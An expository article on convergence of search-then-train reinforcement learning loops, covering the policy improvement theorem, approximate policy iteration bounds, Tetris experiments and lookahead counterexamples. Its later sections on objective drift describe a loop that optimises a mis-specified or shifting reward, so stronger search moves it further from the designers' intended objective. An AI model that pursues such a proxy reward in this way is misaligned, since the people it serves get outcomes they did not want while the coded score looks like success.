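# Convergence and objective drift when a policy is trained on its own search results

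## Policies, value functions and the policy improvement theorem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make sequences of decisions from rewards, which are numbers that score the results of its actions. Some of its strongest programs are trained by repeating two steps. First, a search uses the system's current way of acting to look ahead and find a better move. Training then adjusts the system until it chooses that move without searching, and the next search starts from the stronger player. Researchers call this procedure expert iteration, and it can also be called the search-then-train loop. Its best-known product is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi.

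Whether the training loop produces the policy its designers wanted depends on whether it converges to the best policy under the reward the program computes, and on whether that reward matches what the designers intended. The policy improvement theorem, which dates from the 1950s, settles the first question for an idealised case. Its conditions are also a good guide to what can go wrong outside that case.

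### States, rewards and values

The theory describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (board positions, for example), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward for each current state and action. Earlier history has no further influence, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. The results below are for problems with finitely many states and actions.

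A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected total of discounted future reward from each state when the system follows that policy:

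$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

A companion function, Q, answers a slightly different question: how much is it worth to take action a now, whatever the policy recommends, and to follow the policy from the next state on? The two functions fit together in the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

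$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. There is one such linear equation for each state, and with γ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. A program can solve the system directly, or it can start with arbitrary numbers for V, compute the right-hand side, use the results as the new V, and repeat. Each full pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Updating an estimate using other estimates is called bootstrapping.

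The highest value that any policy can reach from a state is its optimal value, V\*. It satisfies a version of the Bellman equation in which the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^{*}(s') \,\right]$$

This equation also has a single solution. A policy is greedy with respect to a value function if, in every state, it takes an action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Any policy that is greedy with respect to V\* is optimal.

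All these quantities refer to the coded reward, which is the reward the training process computes. The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down, and it does not appear in the equations. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces has a well-defined value function for capturing pieces, but it may still lose many games.

### Searching, and training on what the search chose

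A tree search starts from the present state and uses a model of the problem, such as the rules of a game, to work out what each action would lead to, then what each reply would lead to, and so on. Where it stops before the end of the game, it uses a value estimate. It then carries the values back towards the root, keeping the best option at each choice. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since with 30 moves in each position, a full tree six moves deep has 729 million leaves.

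Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) avoids searching the full tree by making a series of simulated runs (Silver and Barreto, 2022, *Simulation-based search*). In each run, the program moves through states visited in earlier runs, choosing actions that look good so far, usually with a bonus for those whose value is still uncertain. When it reaches a new state, it makes a first estimate of that state's value, either by playing on to the end or by using a learned value function, which is a trained estimate of the true one. It then updates the estimates along the path. After many runs, the tree is deep along promising lines and shallow elsewhere.

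Searching like this at every decision is slow, and a program that only searches starts from the same knowledge each time. Distillation removes that limit by training a network to give the search's answer directly. The network then guides the next search.

Silver and Barreto break algorithms of this type into two operations. Evaluation brings a value function closer to the true values of the current policy. Improvement takes a policy and its true values and returns a policy that is at least as good in every state, and better in at least one unless the original was already optimal. Any procedure that does this is a policy improvement operator. They describe expert iteration and AlphaZero as approximate forms of policy iteration, an older algorithm that alternates the two operations. The search produces the improved policy, and training projects it onto the nearest policy that the network can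 represent.

A policy is a fixed point if the loop returns it unchanged. Ideally, the optimal policies are the only fixed points, and the loop reaches one of them. Exact policy iteration has both properties.

### The theorem and its proof

The policy improvement theorem and policy iteration come from Bellman (1957) and Ronald Howard (1960). Most students now meet them in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, and the argument here has the same shape as theirs. (Some of the book's neighbouring results come without full proofs, which *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (2024) supplies.)

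Take an old policy π and a new policy π′. Suppose that in every state it is at least as good to act once by the new policy and then return to the old one as to follow the old one throughout:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi'(s)) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Then always following the new policy is at least as good as always following the old one, from every state: V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s). If the first inequality is strict in some state, this one is also strict in that state. For policies that choose actions at random, the left-hand side of the first inequality becomes an average over the new policy's actions.

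The proof applies the assumption again and again. By the assumption, one step under the new policy followed by the old policy is worth at least V^π. That one step leads to some state s₁, from which the old policy would now take over. But the assumption holds at s₁ as well, so putting off the return to the old policy by another step cannot lower the total. The same is true at s₂, and so on:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[ r_0 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_1) \right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^{\pi}(s_2) \right] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

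After n steps, the old value function appears only in the last term, which has the factor γⁿ. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, that term is at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as n grows. The other terms then sum to the new policy's total discounted reward.

The new policy may reach states that the old policy never visited, and the proof uses the old policy's value in those states too. Many of the problems with learned values arise from this requirement.

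Policy iteration is an algorithm that applies the theorem repeatedly. It starts with any policy, computes that policy's values exactly, and switches to the greedy policy with respect to those values. It then repeats these steps with the new policy until the values stop changing. Each greedy policy satisfies the theorem's assumption because the best action in a state is worth at least as much as the average of the actions the old policy would take.

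The algorithm must stop because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and each round before the last yields a strictly better one, so no policy repeats. The stopping test should compare values, since two equally good policies could otherwise replace each other forever. The final policy is optimal because, when the greedy policy is no better than the one before it, the two share a value function that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V\*.

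The number of policies is too loose a bound on the number of rounds to be useful, since a problem with 100 states and 10 actions in each has 10^100 deterministic policies. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) restates a much tighter bound by Bruno Scherrer. With S states, A actions and discount γ, the number of rounds is at most about S(A − 1) log(1/(1 − γ)) / log(1/γ). For the problem above, with a discount of 0.9, this is fewer than 20,000 rounds.

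Neither policy evaluation nor policy improvement has to finish before the other begins. Silver and Barreto point out that a program can evaluate and improve one state-action pair at a time, in almost any order, and still approach the optimum, as long as it keeps returning to every pair. A loop that trains only on what its own policy encounters may not meet this condition.

### Looking several steps ahead

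The greedy step in classical policy iteration looks one move ahead, whereas AlphaZero and similar systems look much further. The policy improvement guarantee still holds with this deeper search if the values are exact.

A planner chooses the best sequence of decisions for the next h steps, using the old policy's value function to score the state it reaches at the end. The new policy takes the first action of that plan, then plans again from the next state. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) proved in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* that this policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and equal to it everywhere only if the old one was already optimal.

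Let U(s) be the value of following the best plan of h − 1 steps from s and then the old policy. The plan can copy the old policy at every step, so U is at least V^π. Choosing freely for one more step cannot lower the value, so the best plan of h steps is worth at least U. Therefore, in every state, taking the new policy's first action and then following the best plan of h − 1 steps from the next state is worth at least U. Unrolling this inequality as before shows that the new policy's value is at least U everywhere, and so at least V^π.

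Deeper lookahead also speeds up convergence. Efroni and colleagues show that each round with a lookahead of h steps multiplies the greatest distance from the optimal values by at most γ^h. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 for one step, about 0.59 for five and about 0.35 for ten. For the problem with 100 states, their bound on the number of rounds falls from 19,800 to 4,500 when the lookahead grows from one step to five. With unlimited lookahead, one round is enough because the search itself solves the whole problem.

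These savings require extra computation. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that, if the model is known, dynamic programming (working backwards through tables that cover the states) finds the lookahead policy in time that grows linearly with depth. In a deterministic problem, a tree search from the current state does the same without a table, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially with depth. Working programs therefore sample the tree, which only approximates the step that the theorem covers. Silver and Barreto call AlphaZero's improvement operator heuristic for a related reason.

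### An example with two states

Suppose a system starts in state A, where it has two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1 per step and leaves it in A. Moving gives a reward of 0 and takes it to state B, where it receives a reward of 2 per step forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

The initial policy is to stay. Exact evaluation gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 20. Moving from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, against 10 for staying, so the greedy policy moves. On the next round, A has a value of 18. Staying once and then moving would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less, so the policy doesn't change and the algorithm stops, having found the optimum in one improvement step.

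That result relies on five conditions, which hold for policy iteration in general:

1. The values are exact for the current policy, including in states that the policy does not visit.
2. The improvement holds in every state that the new policy might reach. An average gain over the states that happened to come up in training is not enough.
3. The model that the lookahead uses is correct about next states and rewards.
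4. The policy class, meaning the set of policies that the table or network can represent, contains the improved policy.
5. The reward is given. It is a single fixed function, and the theorem takes it as the definition of better and worse.

Working systems rarely satisfy the first four conditions in full. Backgammon has about 10^20 positions, so a computer that updated a million of them every second would need about three million years for one pass. A program for a problem this large has to estimate values with a network and update them mainly at the positions it reaches in play.

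The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a loop can violate it while meeting all the others. Suppose B also has two actions, both of which remain in B, where action 1 collects the 2 and action 2 collects nothing. In A, action 1 is staying and action 2 is moving. Suppose also that the network can only choose the same action number in both states. Starting from action 1 in both, exact search selects action 2 in A and action 1 in B, a policy worth 18 that the network cannot represent. Runs that stay in A supply training examples only from A, so training shifts the network to action 2 in both states, which is worth 0. Search then selects action 1 in both, since 1 beats 0 in A and 2 beats 0 in B. The network can represent that policy, so the loop returns to its starting point and keeps alternating between policies worth 10 and 0, even though the values and the reward contain no errors.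 Real networks are much more flexible, but they still share parameters between states, so training on one state can alter the action in another.

### When the value of B is wrong

Suppose that in the original problem, where B has no choices, training starts every run in A, looks one step ahead, and updates values only for states that the system visits. B's true value is 20, but its learned value is 10.

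Moving then looks worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, less than the 10 for staying. The system therefore stays in A and never receives the rewards in B that would correct the estimate. Another round of training reproduces the same policy and values. This fixed point is 8 short of the optimum, even though every estimate the system can test with the data it collects is exactly right.

This is a value error, a gap between a learned value and the true expected coded reward. The size of the error matters only if it changes which action the system chooses. An estimate of 12 for B would also be far too low, but moving would then look worth 10.8, which is more than 10, so the system would move and discover B's true value. It moves only when its estimate for B is above 10/0.9, or about 11.1.

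Deeper search can raise the apparent value of moving above 10. If the model predicts B's rewards correctly, a plan of h steps that begins with moving counts h − 1 of B's true rewards before it uses the mistaken estimate, so its apparent value is 18 − 10 × 0.9^h. This is 9 for one step, 9.9 for two and 10.71 for three, so the system moves once it searches three steps ahead. Visiting B would also help, because two bootstrapped updates raise B's estimate from 10 to 11 and then to 11.9, which is enough to change the decision.

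Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result that uses both remedies. Each round of their algorithm runs the current policy once and uses sampled returns to update the values of the states on that run. Whether schemes of this kind converge had long been an open problem. They show that theirs converges to the optimal values with probability one if the lookahead is deep enough, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and every state has a positive chance of being the starting state (a lower bound on the chance of visiting each state also suffices). At a discount of 0.9, their condition requires at least 30 steps of lookahead, ten times what the example needed. The condition is sufficient for every finite problem, but a particular problem may need much less lookahead. The requirement to keep visiting every state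 is harder to dismiss, because without it a loop with shallow search can leave B at 10 forever.

An overestimate, by contrast, can make the policy worse. Suppose B gives a reward of 0.5 per step, so its true value is 5, but its estimated value is 12. Moving from A to B then has an estimated value of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is higher than the 10 from staying, so the system moves. Its true value in A drops from 10 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The policy improvement theorem rules out such a drop when the values are exact.

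This time, however, acting on the mistake produces the data that corrects it. The system receives 0.5 at each step in B, so its estimate for B falls towards 5, and its estimate for A under the policy of moving falls towards 4.5. Staying in A for one step before moving is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, which is more than 4.5, so the next improvement step restores the policy of staying and the value returns to 10. The loop converges, though not monotonically.

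The correction depends on an outcome signal, a result that does not come from the system's own estimates, such as the 0.5 that B actually yields here or the winner of a game. It also requires that the estimate for B can change without affecting the estimates for other states, which is true in a table but may not be in a network. Under these conditions, the loop finds overestimates well but often misses underestimates, because its choices tend to lead it to states it overestimates and away from those it underestimates.

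*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction with a condition that is weaker than requiring exact values but still supports a convergence proof. For one-step lookahead, the reward from one greedy step plus the discounted estimate for the next state must be at least the estimate for the present state. The underestimate of 10 for B meets this condition, because 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The overestimate of 12 fails, because 0.5 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.3. Estimates that are too low therefore need not prevent convergence as long as every state is updated. The system was trapped in A because training never updated a state whose estimate was too low. Efroni and colleagues even suggest starting from the lowest possible values as a way to meet the condition.

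### When the reward in B is wrong

Now suppose that every value is exact and every state receives its updates. The coded reward in B is 2 per step, as in the original problem, but under the intended objective it would be −1. In A, the coded reward matches the intended objective.

Policy iteration proceeds as it did the first time. It compares 18 with 10, chooses the move to B, checks once more and stops. The resulting policy is optimal under the coded reward. But B is worth −10 under the intended objective, so the policy's value from A is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, whereas staying in A would have been worth 10.

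The first four conditions hold here, and the loop has converged as the theorem guarantees. The problem lies in what the fifth condition assumes, because the theorem requires a given reward but does not restrict where that reward comes from. More visits to B do not help, since each one confirms that B gives a reward of 2, and a deeper search only leads to the same conclusion sooner.

Better optimisation can even do damage. If the reward is wrong and the learned value function also underestimates B at 10, as in the earlier example, a one-step search keeps the system in A, where the intended value is 10. The underestimate happens to offset the error in the reward. A three-step search moves the system to B. This would look like a success to anyone who tracked only the coded reward, which gives an increase from 10 to 18, but the intended value falls from 10 to −9.

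The two faults also need different tests. One can find a value error by comparing a state's learned value with the coded reward that the system later collects from it, provided that something makes the system go there. If the reward itself is wrong, this comparison shows no error, because the value function predicts 20 for B and the system collects 20 there. Only information from outside the loop can reveal the problem, such as the judgment of a person who looks at what happens in B and considers it bad.

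### Three things that drift can mean

Objective drift occurs when a trained system comes to pursue something other than the intended objective. The example showed two ways this can happen. The system may act on mistaken estimates of the coded reward, which more data or deeper search can in principle correct. The coded reward may also be wrong, in which case the system learns to pursue the wrong objective, and more data and deeper search make that outcome more likely.

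The third route is an evaluator that changes during training. This cannot happen when a fixed rule decides who has won a game, but it can when the reward comes from people's judgements or from a network that is also being retrained.

Suppose that people rate what the system does in B, giving it 2 per step while B is unfamiliar and 0.5 once they have seen a lot of it. Suppose also that each round of policy iteration is exact for the current ratings. In the first round, B is worth 20 and the system moves to B. As the raters get used to B, its value falls to 5 and the system goes back to A. After a while, B is unfamiliar again and the cycle repeats. The policy never settles, even though every value was correct for the ratings at the time.

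The theorem guarantees monotonic improvement across rounds only if every policy is judged by the same ratings. When the ratings change, its inequalities can't be chained. After the first round, the second policy beats the first by the old ratings, and after the next round, the third policy beats the second by the new ratings. These two results don't establish how the third policy compares with the first.

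With a changing evaluator, the loop can also settle at a point that depends on the history of the ratings. Suppose B is again worth −1 a step by the intended objective, and the raters start by rating it 0.5. This is too generous but does no harm, because moving is worth only 4.5 and the system stays in A. Occasional exploratory visits then make B familiar, and in this version familiarity raises the ratings. When they pass about 1.11 a step, moving becomes worth more than 10 and the system leaves A. From then on the raters see B all the time. If their ratings level off at 2, the final state is the same as under the wrong coded reward, with a policy worth −9 by the intended objective, although the reward at the start of training would have kept the system in A.

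## When values are only estimated, in Tetris and in a four-state counterexample

The policy improvement theorem requires the exact value of every state under the current policy. A program for a large problem has only estimates, so its guarantee depends on how far off they are. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave the standard result in their 1996 textbook *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. Suppose that in every round the learned values lie within e of the current policy's true values, in every state, and that the next policy is greedy with respect to the learned values. Call the policy's largest shortfall from the optimal value, over all states, its loss. In the long run the loss is at most

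$$\frac{2\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is 180e at a discount of 0.9 and 19,800e at 0.99.

### Where the factors come from

The numerator, 2γe, is the most value that one greedy choice can lose. When the greedy step compares two actions, the learned value may be too high by e for the state that one action leads to and too low by e for the state that the other leads to. The chosen action can then lead to a state that is worse by 2e, and one step of discounting makes this loss 2γe.

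The new policy may be worse than the old one by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ) in some state, whereas with exact values it could not be worse in any state. The bound includes one division by 1 − γ because a policy can repeat the same mistake at every step.

The other division by 1 − γ appears because each round starts from the result of the last. If the current policy has loss L, the next has a loss of at most γL + 2γe/(1 − γ). The first term is the most loss that exact policy iteration would leave, and the second is the most that errors in the estimated values can add. Over many rounds, this bound settles at 2γe/(1 − γ)². With e = 1 and γ = 0.9, one choice can add a loss of 1.8, one round can add 18, and the total can build up to 180.

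If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 at a discount of 0.9, so the bound is informative only if e is below about 0.056. At a discount of 0.99, a policy can lose at most 100, so e must be below about 0.005.

The inequality also allows the policy to keep changing forever, with each round gaining in some states and losing in others, as long as the loss stays within the bound. If the policy does stop changing, losses can no longer build up over further rounds, and the bound drops to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 18e and 198e at the two discounts. Bertsekas (2010) proves this sharper version in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*. He describes the general bound as tight in theory, since an example attains it, but conservative in practice. The trapped system in the earlier two-state example also lost much less than its bound allows. Its estimate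 for B was off by 10, so a settled policy could lose up to 180, but it lost 8.

### How a loop comes to cycle

A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. If evaluation assigns one set of weights to each policy, and each set of weights has one greedy policy, then every policy determines its successor. The loop must therefore eventually return to an earlier policy and repeat from there. With exact values, only an optimal policy can be its own successor, and the loop ends there. With approximate values, there may be no policy that is its own successor, and if there is one, it may be poor.

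Bertsekas illustrates this with two states, 1 and 2. His costs appear here as rewards, with the sign reversed. In state 1, the system can try to stay or move to state 2. Trying to stay nearly always succeeds, and gives a reward of 1 when it does. Moving to state 2 gives no reward. State 2 also gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The value function has a single weight w, and assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. This example uses a discount factor of 0.9.

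Under the policy of leaving, every reward is zero, so w is 0. Staying then looks better because it gives a reward of 1. Under the policy of staying, state 1 is worth about 10. The system is almost never in state 2, so the fit gives that state almost no weight and sets w to about 10. State 2 now has a learned value of 20, although its true value is about 9. By these estimates, leaving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the greedy policy leaves. The loop alternates forever between a policy worth about 10 and one worth 0.

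If the reward for staying is −1 instead, the loop converges, but possibly to the wrong policy. Leaving is now optimal, with a value of 0. Under the policy of staying, however, w is about −10, which gives state 2 a learned value of about −20. Leaving is then estimated at about −18 and staying at about −10, so a loop that starts with staying never switches and loses about 10 compared with the optimal policy. A loop that starts with leaving keeps the optimal policy.

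Bertsekas also gives a way to rule out cycles. The designer can group the states and make each state's learned value a weighted average of the group values, with fixed, nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Policies then always converge, and the sharper bound applies. The restriction excludes many value functions, including the one in this example, where state 2 is defined to have twice the value of state 1.

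### Tetris

In Tetris, pieces fall one at a time onto a wall, and the player chooses each piece's rotation and where it lands. A full row disappears and scores a point, and the game ends when the wall reaches the top. A board 10 squares wide and 20 high, with seven shapes of piece, has more than 10^61 states.

Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996), in *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, trained a Tetris player whose value function had 22 weights. One was a constant term, and the others multiplied the heights of the ten columns, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes. For each piece, the program chose the placement that maximised the number of rows removed plus the learned value of the resulting board. In each round, it played 100 games with the current policy, refitted the weights by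 least squares, and switched to the greedy policy for the new weights.

A parameter λ set how much the fit relied on earlier estimates. At λ = 0, the training target for a position was the reward on the next move plus the old estimate of the resulting position. At λ = 1, the target was the number of points the program scored in the rest of that game. Values in between mixed the two.

The starting weights scored in the low tens. Within 15 rounds, the best policies averaged between 2,730 and 3,183 points at each λ from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, and 1,941, 2,103 and 1,054 points at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At λ = 1 the method did not make satisfactory progress, which Bertsekas and Ioffe attribute to the large variation in score from game to game. So bootstrapping on imperfect estimates worked better here than training on outcomes alone.

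Scores peaked after a few rounds and then gradually became much worse with every method that had worked at all. Bertsekas and Ioffe had no explanation. The weights of the best policies did not look different in kind from those the loop later settled on. A variant that played only about five games per round and moved the weights part of the way towards each new fit behaved similarly. Its peak score of 4,470 was the highest of several hundred five-game averages, so luck probably accounts for some of it.

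They also tried a different coded reward, which penalised each increase in the wall's maximum height over the next N pieces, with N between 10 and 100, and added a penalty for losing. This reward varied less from game to game. The best player trained on it scored 3,554 points in the ordinary game, somewhat more than the best player trained on points, and λ = 1 now worked too, reaching 1,015. The number of pieces had to be fixed because a good player survives longer and so accumulates more height increases over a whole game than a bad one, which means an unlimited count would have penalised good play.

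Other researchers later tuned the same 22 weights by random search, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that score well and tries new ones near them. According to Bertsekas, this gave average scores of 600,000 to 900,000, about 200 times those from policy iteration. The features could therefore represent a far better player than policy iteration had found.

Random search selects weights by game results, without measuring the accuracy of the values. Policy iteration relies on the hypothesis that more accurate values lead to better moves. In *Approximate policy iteration*, Bertsekas (2011) calls this hypothesis reasonable but not self-evident, and says it may be false in a given problem. To choose a move, the program only needs to rank the boards it could reach next. A fit that reduces the average error over all positions may still rank those few boards badly.

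Oscillation is a doubtful explanation for the poor Tetris scores. In 2010 Bertsekas thought the results suggested that policy iteration was cycling between poor policies, and in 2011 he wrote that oscillation "may be responsible". But policy-gradient methods and approximate linear programming, which do not make greedy jumps from policy to policy, also got no further than a few thousand points with the same features. Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* reports experiments suggesting that numerical instability caused both the early decline and the other methods' low scores. In *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (2013), Scherrer tested the original algorithm on Tetris again, got different results, and traced the difference to a minor error in the original implementation. The decline in Tetris is poor evidence of cycling,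 although the two-state example proves that cycling can happen.

### Taking smaller steps

Wagner's explanation of why greedy updates oscillate does not depend on Tetris. Policy-gradient methods change action probabilities in small steps, in the direction that raises the score. He shows that a greedy update amounts to an infinitely long step in such a direction, which can overshoot a good policy lying between two bad ones.

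One of his examples has two decisions in a row that the program cannot tell apart. It earns a reward of 1 only if it goes left the first time and right the second. If the program always goes left, switching to right at the second decision would earn the reward, so the greedy update makes it always go right. It then never reaches the second decision, and switching to left at the first would earn the reward, so the next update makes it always go left again. Both policies score 0. A program that goes left with probability p scores p(1 − p) on average, with a maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Small updates move p toward 1/2 from either side, but full greedy updates keep switching it between 0 and 1.

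Sham Kakade and John Langford had turned small steps into an algorithm with a guarantee in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Conservative policy iteration keeps the old policy π most of the time and follows the proposed policy π′ with a small probability α at each step. The analysis rests on an identity that researchers now call the performance difference lemma. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is what the system gains by taking action a once instead of following π. The lemma expresses the difference between two policies as a sum of advantages:

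$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

This follows from writing each advantage as the expected value of r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t). In the discounted sum, each V^π(s_t) with t > 0 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the total reward under π′ minus V^π(s₀).

The policy improvement theorem follows from the lemma, because a new policy whose advantages are never negative cannot be worse than the old one. If some advantages are negative, the new policy can look good on the training data and still be worse. The lemma averages advantages over the states the new policy visits, but the data come from the old policy, and the new policy may lead to states where it does badly.

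With a small α, the two sets of states stay close to each other. The probability that the mixed policy has departed from the old one before step t is 1 − (1 − α)^t, which is small for the early steps that matter most. Let G be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, weighted by discount, and let M be the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. Kakade and Langford show that the mixed policy gains at least

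$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left( G - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)} \right)$$

The benefit grows in proportion to α, and for small α the possible harm grows with its square, so whenever G is positive, a small enough step is guaranteed to raise the value. That step may have to be tiny. With a discount of 0.9, G = 0.1 and M = 1, the formula gives a possible loss of as much as 17 for a full step and a gain of at least 0.0014 for α = 0.003.

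In return, the algorithm needs accurate advantages only on average over the states it visits. It can estimate them from an outcome signal by trying an action in one of those states and then following the old policy. Each accepted step truly improves the policy, so the algorithm cannot cycle.

The final policy can still be far from optimal. The loop stops when no proposal has a worthwhile average advantage on the states that the current policy visits, but an optimal policy may visit other states. Applying the lemma to an optimal policy bounds the remaining loss. This bound grows with the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often the training runs do. Kakade and Langford therefore recommend starting the runs from a wide spread of states.

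### Four states in which search increases the error

The problems so far came from value functions that could not represent the true values, or from incomplete data. Efroni and colleagues found another problem, which arises when the loop combines a deep search with a short evaluation. It occurs even with a perfect model, a table that can hold any values, no noise, and updates to every state in every round.

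Exact evaluation of a policy is expensive, so practical programs often stop early. They follow the policy for m steps, add up the discounted rewards, and add the old estimate of the state they have reached, discounted by γ^m. This sum is called an m-step return. With one-step lookahead the shortcut is harmless, and each round still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a search of h > 1 steps, Efroni and colleagues prove that a round can multiply it by

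$$\gamma^m + \gamma^h$$

The counterexample uses four states, a discount of 0.9 and a five-step search. From the start, s₀, the system can go up to s₃ for a reward of 1, then receive 1 at every later step, forever. It can also go right to s₁ for a single reward of 4.0951, the discounted value of five rewards of 1. From s₁ it can stay or move to s₂, where it remains, and it receives no further reward in either state. Going up is optimal and has a value of 10, while s₁ and s₂ have a value of 0.

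The learned values start at −10 for s₁ and 0 for every other state. They should be 10 for s₀ and s₃ and 0 for s₁, so the largest error is 10.

In one round, if the system goes up, a five-step search counts five rewards of 1 and then uses the learned value of s₃, which is 0, for a total of 4.0951. If it goes right, the search counts the single reward of 4.0951 and plans to reach s₂, whose learned value is also 0, before the fifth step. The totals are equal, so the search may choose right.

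There is a second tie in s₁. The system can move to s₂ at once, or stay for now and move later, and both plans have value 0. Suppose the search chooses to stay. On the next step it plans again, finds the same tie and chooses to stay again. The policy therefore never leaves s₁, even though every plan includes leaving.

Evaluation follows the policy rather than the plan. With m = 5, the return from s₀ consists of the reward of 4.0951, four steps with no reward, and the old estimate of s₁, which is discounted to −10 × 0.9⁵ = −5.9049. The new learned value of s₀ is therefore −1.8098, and its error grows from 10 to 11.8098, a factor of 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁵ = 1.18. With m = 30, the old estimate is discounted much more heavily, so the new value is 3.67 and the error is multiplied by 0.63.

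The γ^h term arises because the search underestimated the value of s₃ at the end of its plan and so did not choose the better route. The γ^m term arises because the evaluation ended in s₁ and used the bad value estimate there, which the search had planned to avoid.

The proof that the factor cannot be larger splits the error into the same two parts. Let E be the largest error before the round. The optimal value exceeds the new estimate by the policy's shortfall from optimal plus the amount by which the evaluation underestimates the policy's value. Under a consistency condition that the example satisfies, the first part is at most γ^h E, because the search replaces the old estimates with real rewards for h steps. The second is at most γ^m E, because the evaluation does the same for m steps. An overestimate is at most γ^m E.

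When h and m are equal, the factor falls below 1 only if γ^h is under one half. This takes 7 steps at a discount of 0.9 and 69 at 0.99.

The loop does not diverge in this example, even though the factor is above 1. After the first round, the learned value of s₃ has risen to 4.0951. The next search computes a total of 6.51 for going up and 4.0951 for going right, so it goes up. The largest error drops to 3.49, and later rounds reduce it further. Efroni and colleagues note that they proved only that the error can grow, not that the method fails to converge. In their tests on a small grid with one rewarding square and a discount of 0.97, the faulty method still converged when there was no noise, but for h above 1 it needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls as their corrected version. Longer returns narrowed the gap.

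### Training on the values that the search found

Efroni and colleagues' correction replaces the old estimate at the end of the m-step return with the value that the search computed for the state reached, looking h − 1 steps ahead. This requires no extra computation, since the search that chose the last move already evaluated that state. In the example, the search value of s₁ is 0, because a plan from there can reach s₂. The return from s₀ becomes 4.0951 for every m, and the error falls to 5.9049, which is γ^h times its old size. They prove that this factor holds in general.

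TDLeaf, an earlier algorithm for chess and other games, used search values this way as a rule of thumb. Efroni and colleagues suggest the same change for AlphaGo Zero, but whether the counterexample applies to it depends on how it forms its training targets.

They also allow for noise. If each training target is off by at most e, and each chosen move falls short of the best one by at most d according to the search, the long-run loss is at most

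$$\frac{2\gamma^h e + d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}$$

With h = 1 and d = 0, this reduces to the classical bound. At a discount of 0.9, the multiple of e falls from 180 for one step of search to about 29 for five and 11 for ten. At 0.99, it falls from 19,800 for one step to about 3,900 for five and 306 for fifty. Deeper search does not reduce the multiple of d in the same way, and with five steps at a discount of 0.9 it is still 24. Deep search therefore protects the policy from bad values only to the extent that the search is accurate, and a program that samples its tree is subject to both errors.

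### A lookahead deep enough for convergence

All of this assumes that the loop updates every state in every round, but a program that learns from play updates only the states on its path. Convergence is harder to guarantee with such partial updates. The proof by Efroni and colleagues relies on inequalities between values that must hold in all states at once, and updating only a few states can break them.

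Winnicki and Srikant avoid those inequalities by asking for a deeper search. Their returns also end in search values, and they show that with a lookahead of H steps the expected training target is closer to the optimal value than the current estimate is, by a fixed factor, whenever

$$\gamma^{H-1} + 2\,(1+\gamma^m)\,\frac{\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma} < 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor, and its first term is the error that remains in the search values. The second term limits how far the true value of the search policy can be from those values, and it also becomes small as H grows. Each target reduces the largest error regardless of which states receive it, so the order of the updates no longer matters as long as every state keeps getting them. Shrinking step sizes average out the noise of single runs.

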